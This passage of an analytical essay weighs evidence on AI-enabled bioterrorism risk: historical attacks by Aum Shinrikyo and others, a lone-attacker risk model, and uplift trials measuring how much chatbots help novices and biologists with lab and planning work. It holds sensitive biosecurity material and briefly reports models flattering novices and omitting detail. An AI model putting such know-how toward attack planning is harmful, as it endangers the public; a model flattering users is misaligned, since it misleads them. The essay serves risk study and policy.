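People might mistake even a large man-made epidemic for a natural outbreak, and failed attempts are much easier to miss. Japanese police collected samples after Aum Shinrikyo sprayed bacteria over a residential area, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Records are incomplete even for known cases. START (2016), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, could determine how long planning took for only 262 incidents, about half of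 those it studied.

If there is one serious attempt every five years and the public learns of one in five, public cases will be 25 years apart on average, and the chance of seeing none in twenty months is 94%. Slow harms may produce no reportable event, as with the small cybercrimes in the first section.

Delay, rising risk and poor detection compound one another. Suppose the rate that starts at 0.1% and doubles every six months describes how often attackers *begin* plots that will succeed. If each plot takes nine months and the public learns of AI's role in half of them, the chance of a blank record after two years is 99.8%. By then the rate has reached 1.6% a year.

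### The anthropic shadow

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. In their main example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some long period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

Of 1,000 planets that face these odds, about 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who trusted the historical record would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

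They wrote mainly about natural hazards, which scientists often estimate from long geological records. They also criticised a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. They argued that the Earth's survival is not evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to discuss it if such a collision had destroyed the Earth.

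Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that long survival is evidence of a low rate of deadly eruptions, because planets where they are frequent rarely stay inhabited for long. He argues that counting survival as evidence cancels the bias, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose people look back over ten periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They know that humanity survives one eruption in ten, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 50% or 10% per period. Among worlds that survive all ten periods, a history with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable if the chance is 50%, which is the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all ten periods is 154 times as probable if the chance is 10%. Dividing 154 by 3.9 gives odds of about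 40 to 1 in favour of 10%, the same odds people would get by counting eruptions and ignoring survivorship.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. She would have been alive whatever happened on Earth, so she has no survivorship problem and can use the observed frequency. People on Earth have the same geological evidence, and he sees no reason they should reach a different answer.

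His argument depends on how to treat one's own existence as evidence, which is disputed. Commenters on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated it for the Cold War. One approach is to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If the group is everyone who ever lives, finding yourself alive after the Cold War suggests that the risk of nuclear extinction was low, because safer worlds contain more people who live after it. If the group includes only people who live after the dangerous period, survival is no evidence either way, and the anthropic shadow applies. The post's author called that an odd choice of group, and it is hard to justify because it leaves out the people whose deaths are in question.

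The dispute matters for claims that AI will cause human extinction. Suppose someone said in April 2025 that AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone each year, and a listener gave the claim even odds of being true. On Thomas's view, the listener should now think it about 24% likely to be true, as with a similar claim about any other catastrophe. If the shadow argument is right, the listener should stay at 50%, because no human could have lived to observe extinction. Thomas's view is more convincing here, because a Martian who had heard the same claim would think it less likely after watching humanity survive.

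The dispute hardly matters for an attack that leaves most people alive. Humanity would survive an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, so the formula used by Ćirković and colleagues gives no bias. If the formula instead used one person's chance of dying, in a world of eight billion people, correcting for the bias would raise an estimate of 1.5% a year only to 1.50002%.

### Too little time or latent danger?

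People who think too little time has passed and people who think the danger is latent agree that models have made attacks easier. The first group expects an attack eventually even if nothing else changes, while the second thinks there may not be one until a willing attacker appears.

The two readings merge once someone estimates how often such attackers will appear. If a willing and competent group appears once every fifty years, and a model gives it an even chance of success, the risk is 1% a year.

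Either reading can be used to excuse any length of time without a catastrophe. The claim that too little time has passed is testable only if it includes a rate and a delay. If the claimed risk is 50% a year from April 2025, with a nine-month delay, the continued absence of catastrophe would count against the claim by a factor of 10 around May 2029. With a five-year delay, that would take until August 2033. The claim becomes untestable if its supporters lengthen the delay each time the date passes.

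A claim of rapidly rising risk is easier to refute than a claim of low, constant risk, though restarting the clock with every new model can look like the same trick. Less than six years without a catastrophe would give a factor of 10 against the rate that starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every six months. Reaching the same factor against a constant 0.1% would take about 2,300 years. Alexander contrasts rising risks with a pundit's warning, at every election, that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. The chance of that has no reason to grow with each election.

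The claim that a model has a latent danger doesn't predict when harm will occur, so people who make it have to say what condition is missing and what would happen if it were met. Software testers face a similar problem, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses. A program may pass every test because it works, or because the tests never include the inputs that make it fail. Testers need another kind of evidence to rule out the second explanation. Likewise, a billion conversations with well-meaning users do not test what a model would do for someone who intends harm.

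Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems and is therefore "functionally unfalsifiable". That objection would be fair against any warning that AI will show no sign of danger until it can kill everyone. Such a warning could still be true, but a period without signs of danger would not be evidence against it.

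The claim of latent danger from misuse predicts that existing models would give real help to someone who wanted to do harm. If determined attackers kept failing with a model's help, supporters of the claim could reply that the attackers lacked skill, but they would then have to say, before the next attempt, how much skill would be enough.

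## The history of attackers: why mass-casualty attempts are rare

People who think the danger is latent usually attribute the absence of catastrophe to a lack of willing attackers. The history of terrorism gives some idea of how rare such people are and how far they got. It also gives sceptics the argument that if hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, the number of people who could may not matter much.

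### What terrorists have managed so far

Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside any government. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), describes a cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, which recruited from among Japan's best students. In March 1995 it released nerve gas in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, or 14 according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

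The cult's biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Bleek reports that it released tonnes of material meant to be deadly, and that members who accidentally inhaled some did not fall ill. The head of the programme had studied virology at doctoral level but had no practical feel for working with bacteria. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a harmful strain, and that it would have failed at later steps if it had. The cult's leader decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

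Much of this history comes from Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which drew on interviews with imprisoned members of the cult. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought the cult's experience showed that chemical weapons were easier for terrorists than biological ones. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

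Islamic State had more territory and people than Aum but did little better. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. According to CTC Sentinel, it produced crude chlorine devices and a mustard gas weaker than that used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer in charge of stopping them said the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. Militants also tried to make the poison ricin in Britain, Germany and India, but none managed to use it.

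The deadliest biological attack of recent decades came from an expert. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, acted alone.

Counts of biological attacks vary with the definition, but all are low. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, some of them hoaxes or threats, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites nine deaths over the same years. Chemical attacks are about ten times as common. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found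 353.

Attacks with ordinary weapons have killed far more people than chemical or biological attacks. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times the toll of the anthrax letters. In East Asia, the Tokyo nerve gas attack injured more people than any other terrorist attack between 1970 and 2020, according to *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*. The deadliest was a conventional attack that killed 184 people in Urumqi, China.

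### Why so few people try

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports that biosecurity professionals think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. Attackers can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and if they vaccinate their own side first, they are likely to reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

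Righetti collected similar arguments from experts and earlier research. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which doesn't require killing as many people as possible. A contagious disease might also kill the people they claim to fight for. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person.

These reasons apply best to groups with political aims. Righetti also lists people who might want an epidemic for its own sake, including doomsday cultists and some extreme environmentalists. Lone attackers may care less about whom they kill, since they have fewer allies to protect. Someone who wants to kill hundreds of thousands of people can't do it with a gun, so the low price and reliability of guns won't dissuade them.

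The same distinction limits another of Olvera's points. She argues that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch to disease. That is a good argument about people who are choosing between weapons, but it doesn't apply to the few whose aim only a disease could achieve.

Difficulty may also put people off. Righetti suggests that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If so, few people want to attempt an attack partly because few have the skill to carry one out, and a model that made success more likely would lead more people to try. Researchers quoted in CTC Sentinel say that terrorists favour accessible, reliable technologies and are often good at adopting what others have invented. Militants have already used AI to plan conventional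 attacks.

Some evidence suggests that attackers do not easily become interested in using disease as a weapon. COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus can do, but according to a study Righetti cites, it did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. He adds that lone attackers might react differently.

### How many people have the skill

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and almost none of the recipients become terrorists. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them for a weapon. But the lack of attacks by these biologists is strong evidence that few of them want to attack only if many of them could carry out an attack.

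Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the published genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a policy research institute, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them had the basic skills and access to the right equipment. He thought about a third of these could work out the method from published papers without help, which gave 6,000 to 10,000 people. Including private companies could as much as triple that number.

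Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and scientists in industry, and narrowed them to between 40 and 70. He assumed that one in ten knows how to do a particularly difficult late step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised and unnoticed for hundreds of days.

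The two experts disagreed mainly about how hard the late step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. The assumption about unsupervised access makes the biggest difference. Without that assumption, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. The number of capable Americans therefore depends heavily on how closely laboratories watch their staff. Someone who learned the method from an AI model would still need unsupervised access to a laboratory.

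Righetti's count is much closer to Sharkey's than to Montague's. He estimates that 89,000 people worldwide could do it without AI's help. If they are distributed across countries the way he assumes the wider groups are, more than 20,000 of them are in the United States. He includes people with no laboratory job because he thinks a determined person could buy the equipment and set up at home.

### A model of the lone attacker

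Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. His model combines ability with willingness. It covers attacks by one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, so it would exclude Aum Shinrikyo. They make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The chance of such an epidemic in a given year is roughly:

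**people who can afford it × share able to make the virus × share able to overcome practical obstacles × share who try that year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic**

Righetti does the calculation separately for three types of people and adds the results. The table shows his central estimates for a world without AI's help and for a future in which models have crossed two thresholds.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
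|---|---|---|---|
| People who can afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, without AI's help | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, thresholds crossed | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI's help | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, thresholds crossed | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

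Models cross the first threshold if a controlled trial finds that they enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. They cross the second if graduates using a model write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Both thresholds are much harder to reach than a high score on a written test.

The practical obstacles include getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti expects about two-thirds of the capable biologists, and between a quarter and a third of the others, to overcome them. He gives a release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, partly because experts disagree about whether any virus described in published research would spread widely among people.

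Righetti ran the calculation many times, each time drawing every number at random from a range he considered plausible, so his totals differ from the product of his central estimates. Without AI's help, the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If models cross both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the chance rises to 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biologists are.

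Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model. Their median estimates of the rise were 0.1% to 0.6% a year. They had read Righetti's draft first, so the similarity to his figures is weak confirmation. Some of them also gave ranges for the same quantity that didn't overlap. Righetti's totals are close to the 0.3% and 1.5% in the running example from the section on probability, but he used the same survey for some of his inputs.

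Righetti's model leaves out larger groups and states. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson complained in TIME that people working on AI risk are "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist. Mauroni, a sceptic, highlighted the same complaint in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Righetti chose lone attackers because they are among the least able today, so an AI model could make the most difference to them. He regards his estimate as a lower bound on total biological risk.

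### Does scarce motive make wider ability harmless?

Giving more people the ability to carry out an attack can matter even if very few want to. Sceptics argue that it would change little, because attacks are rare for lack of motive. But suppose that ten people in the world each year want to cause an epidemic and that 1% of them are able to. A capable attacker then appears about once every ten years. If a model raises the share to 11%, there will be eleven times as many capable attackers, or about one a year, even though the number of people who want to cause an epidemic hasn't changed.

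The argument is stronger if very few people want to cause an epidemic. If only one person per century does, the same model shortens the average wait for a capable attacker from 10,000 years to about 900. Capable attackers would still appear eleven times as often, but a developer could reasonably decide that other dangers matter more.

Giving more people the ability to attack would also add little risk if most of those who want to attack already have the skill, as Ivins did. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Righetti thinks biologists are ten times as likely as science graduates to try, but he expects models to only double biologists' success rate in the laboratory, from 20% to 40%. If every attacker were a biologist, the risk in his scenario would double instead of rising sevenfold.

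If motive and skill rarely occur in the same person, a model that helps novices is much more dangerous. According to Transformer, motivated people rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will supply the missing expertise to malicious but otherwise average people. Terrorists are often educated, but usually in subjects that don't teach the skills for such an attack. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and that engineering was the most popular subject.

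Righetti's estimates also suggest that most people with a motive to make such a virus are not biologists. If his rates apply to everyone in the three groups, including people without the skill, two or three people a year would spend at least a month trying to make one. Only about one every 20 years would be a biologist with a laboratory PhD. Almost all the others would fail without help.

Righetti concludes that a model would need to enable novices to succeed within three to six months to raise the overall risk much, because most would give up. Of those willing to spend a month on the project, he expects 32% to continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey he used, most of the graduates' chance of success came from the few who would persist for at least a year.

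His scenario also assumes that willingness doubles among people without a laboratory PhD once models can help them. The doubling is his own judgement, and no experiment or historical case supports the exact number. A rough calculation from his central estimates suggests that the risk would be about 40% lower without it, or roughly 0.6% a year instead of 1.05%. The lower figure suits readers who think motive is fixed, though those who think feasibility creates motive might find even the doubling too cautious.

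The two changes reinforce each other. If 10% of science graduates could make the virus but no more of them wanted to, Righetti's model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year but their ability stayed the same, it would give fewer than 33,000. With both changes, it would give more than 100,000.

### What this implies about the quiet period

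A shortage of attackers suggests that the threshold was too low if the shortage will last, and that the danger is latent if it is temporary (see the first section). But if willing people already exist and lack only skill, effective help from a model would make a successful attack possible, and there may have been none so far only because too little time has passed.

The explanation that safeguards worked also depends on people being willing to attack, because a filter can only stop someone who asks for help. At Righetti's rates, four or five people worldwide would have started work on a virus in the twenty months since April 2025, or about nine if willingness had doubled. Some of them would not have used an AI model. A developer's filters may therefore have had almost nobody to stop, although stopping even one capable person could have prevented an epidemic.

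### Why the historical cases cannot settle it

Batalis points out that researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. She told Transformer that this is too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

The uncertainty is large even if the records are complete. Righetti judged that in the past 30 years, about two people with science degrees had pursued biological weapons and might have chosen a contagious virus if they could. A count of two gives a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one case every 120 years to one every four years.

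The records are probably incomplete, because police don't have to report every plot they stop and may prefer to keep some quiet. About eight ricin incidents in the United States this century are publicly known, or roughly one every three years. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year there intend to use ricin, at least 30 times the rate of public incidents. Terrorism also rises and falls over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so the average over past decades could be a poor guide to the next decade.

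The lack of attacks by skilled biologists can't show which estimate of the number of capable Americans is right. If 8,000 people have the skill and 0.3 per million of them try each year, there will be one attempt about every 400 years. If only 55 people have the skill, there will be one about every 60,000 years. We should expect decades without an attempt in either case.

The best-known cases also support different conclusions. Aum had the motive and the money but lacked the right skills, and it kept trying after repeated failures. Its case supports the worry that a competent adviser could make a determined group dangerous. Bleek warns that failed attacks may be signs of more successful ones to come. Ivins had the skill and, if the FBI was right, carried out an attack that killed five people. His case suggests that experts are the people to watch, and that even an expert's attack can fall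 far short of a catastrophe.

Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, recommended biological weapons in his manifesto but used a bomb and guns. There is no evidence that he obtained a biological agent. He may have thought a biological attack would be too difficult, in which case an AI model might have changed his choice, or he may have preferred weapons he could aim. Historical records describe very few people who considered a biological attack and gave up, and even fewer who explained why. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information may be able to reduce the uncertainty about people's willingness to attempt such attacks more than outside researchers can.

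## Controlled trials: does passing the test mean people can do more?

There have been few attackers to study, and hardly any of them explained what stopped them. Researchers can instead recruit people who mean no harm and give them a harmless task of similar difficulty. In an uplift trial, they randomly choose who may use an AI model and who has only older tools, usually the internet. The two groups should then be alike in skill and patience, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

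A controlled trial measures how much a model raises the chance of success in the expected-harm formula. The researchers supply the attempts, so they don't need a real attacker or a catastrophe. If a model has met a trigger, but people who use it do no better at practical work than people who don't, the trigger probably came too early for that model. Researchers can learn this from a trial within months.

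### The virology test

The troubleshooting questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test test the practical knowledge that virologists gain in the lab. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. The experts averaged 22%, well above the success rate for guessing, which ranges from one in 16 with four statements to about one in 1,000 with ten. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

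In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists. The result shocked Jasper Götting and his team at SecureBio, according to Transformer. Götting came to think people call this kind of knowledge "tacit" because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

A high score did not show whether a beginner could use the model's knowledge. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who later helped test this wrote that nobody knew how far o3's result translated into practical help for novices.

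### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques and worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

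Participants were given five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

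The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, the first two triggers listed in the first section. The safety filters were switched off, so they could not explain any failure of the models to help.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The groups differed most in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5%, and less likely to arise by chance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

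Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps. The share of people who completed a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The exception was the final step in assembling the DNA, so the models may have helped people start and get further without helping them finish.

### What nine finishers can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and outside forecasters had also expected higher rates and a clear advantage for AI. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

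The nine finishers are some evidence against a large benefit from AI. If AI had tripled each person's chance of finishing, about seven of the nine should have come from the AI group, but only four did. By a rough calculation, that result is 6.5 times as probable if AI made no difference as it is if AI tripled the chance, and 2.5 times as probable as it is if AI doubled it. In the running example from the section on probability, it would take about 155 years without a catastrophe to reach a likelihood ratio of 6.5. The trial reached it in eight weeks, though only against the narrower claim that mid-2025 models greatly help novices with these tasks.

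The first threshold in Righetti's model of the lone attacker requires an extra 10% of science graduates to succeed. In the Active Site trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, so an extra 10% is unlikely for these models and novices, at least within eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. In the first section's invented example, multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 would raise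 expected deaths from 20 a year to 28.

None of the percentages is an attacker's chance of success. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But participants had only 156 hours for the full programme, about four working weeks, and could not study at home, which made it harder.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

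Many people read the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on physical skill that chatbots can't teach, and some of what participants reported fits that reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

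But even without AI, novices grew cells better than the designers had expected. More than half of the internet group succeeded, although the task involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, both standard examples of skills that people supposedly learn only from a mentor. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills.

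Some participants also failed because they used the wrong pieces of DNA. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the model transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong pieces as well as right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

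On this count, up to 41% of the people who started from a correct plan completed the hands-on part. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received and followed correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more capable. Even so, the AI group seems to have lost much of its possible advantage because of wrong advice.

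How people used the models may have mattered too. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer that a virologist would spot and follow with a better question. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But the heaviest AI users were no more likely than the others to succeed at growing cells.

If the main obstacle is physical skill, better models will change little until robots can do the handwork or better tools can teach it. The gap between test scores and laboratory performance will shrink with each new model if theLLM's bad advice is the bigger problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They think future trials might show more uplift.

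### Trials on paper

AI helps novices far more on tasks that involve no physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high.

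The problems included the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology. Novices with AI had access to models including o3 and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They scored about 28% on the test, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet and 22% for expert virologists. In a laboratory, however, novices with the same models could not reliably outdo other novices.

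The models often scored even higher when working alone, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. On one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper, and the AI group did no better than the internet group, scoring 53% against 58%. Much of a model's value to a novice may therefore lie in finding the right information. However, the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and some models refused to answer.

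*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Amazon's researchers, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan.

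A model not yet released to the public met that standard only for radiological attacks. In all four fields, however, specialists rated enough of its instructions as expert-level to pass a separate threshold for instruction quality. In biology, 19% of the plans they assessed were expert-level, against a required 10%, but the biological plans as a whole were not materially better than those from people who had only the internet. A company that relied on the instruction-quality threshold alone would have reported a danger in all four fields, while the comparison with internet users supported that conclusion in only one. Amazon then added safeguards and found on retesting that the model no longer met the standard for radiological attacks. Because the standard was strict, it could have missed smaller gains in the other fields.

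### Trained people and newer models

All these trials tested people with little or no training. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skills and is better at catching a model's mistakes, so the same advice may help them more. In OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4, published in 2024, AI raised the accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for 50 experts and by 0.25 for 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

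Newer models have produced clearer gains. In 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. They scored 0.64 out of 1 on written biological planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. None of their plans was fully workable. According to Transformer, exercises at Google and Anthropic suggested that models generally speed up experts' research but can confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor judgement.

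| Participants | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (Zhang and colleagues) | Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Doctoral-level biologists (Anthropic, 2026) | Written planning tasks | 37% | 64% |
| Novices (Hong and colleagues) | Growing cells in a laboratory | 55% | 69% |
| Novices (Hong and colleagues) | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages measure different things, and Anthropic's biologists used a newer model than the novices did. But the tasks with large gains are all written ones. The biologists' result is the most worrying in the table, because trained people are the most likely to be able to make a better plan work. Testing whether they would succeed more often with AI would require a laboratory trial with trained participants, which would be harder to design than Active Site's.

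For the newest models, much of the evidence comes from tests of the models or from work outside biology. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Newer models can therefore add a lot to what a person achieves, at least where the model can do most of the work on a computer. METR compared one model with another, so its figure leaves out whatever the older model already added. Companies that measure uplift against a baseline from before such models would need to include that earlier gain.

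AI agents seem to be weaker at laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratories' records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge they had failed to apply. An experienced biologist could supply such hints, but a novice probably couldn't.

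Anthropic's assessments have become more serious since the Active Site trial. In August 2026, it wrote that Claude Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. In September, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 still could not replace the rare top experts. Both judgements are about the models' abilities, and the Active Site result is a reason to ask how much those abilities would help a person working in a laboratory.

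### Thresholds that rest on a test score

For novices in mid-2025, expert-level performance on the virology test was too low a threshold. The models had passed it and no safety filter blocked their help, yet the people using them were not much more likely to finish the work. The test failed to track practical ability, which is one kind of miscalibration. This result also weakens the other explanations for the absence of catastrophe in that period and for that group. A safeguard has little to prevent if the help it blocks would not have worked, and an ability that people don't gain can't be a latent danger.

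A more practical test, like the one Karnofsky proposed, would fix this. The Active Site trial was close to such a test, and the mid-2025 models would not have passed. A company that tied its trigger to a trial like this would have waited longer before calling its models dangerous.

However, a trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. Active Site held its last session in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new randomised controlled trial (RCT) about every six months to check the written tests. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects in the real world.

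A test score can therefore be a poor sign that danger has arrived and still be a useful early warning. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 came sixteen months after o3's virology score. If the statement is right, a company that started building protections in response to the score had over a year to do so. A company that dropped its protections because of the Active Site result would be relying on how beginners performed with models that are now more than a year old.

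## Forecasts of harm tied to a capability threshold

A trial can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but somebody still has to judge how much that help raises the chance of an epidemic. That judgement is more useful if they make it before a model reaches the threshold. A biologist might say in 2024 that a model with expert-level knowledge of virology would be very dangerous. By the end of 2026, such models have been public for well over a year and there has been no attack. She can now say that she only meant a small risk or had a better model in mind, her critics can say that she predicted an attack by now, and nobody can check who is right. If she had put the risk at 1.5% a year in 2024, she would have to defend that figure, and her critics could not treat one year without an attack as a failed prediction.

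A conditional forecast is the most direct way to tie a forecast of harm to a capability threshold. The forecaster estimates the probability of some harm as things stand, and then the probability if a model has reached a stated capability. The difference is the forecaster's estimate of how much reaching the threshold changes the risk. Developers did not give such figures with their biological thresholds, but outside researchers have collected some.

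### A fivefold rise, if a model matched the virologists

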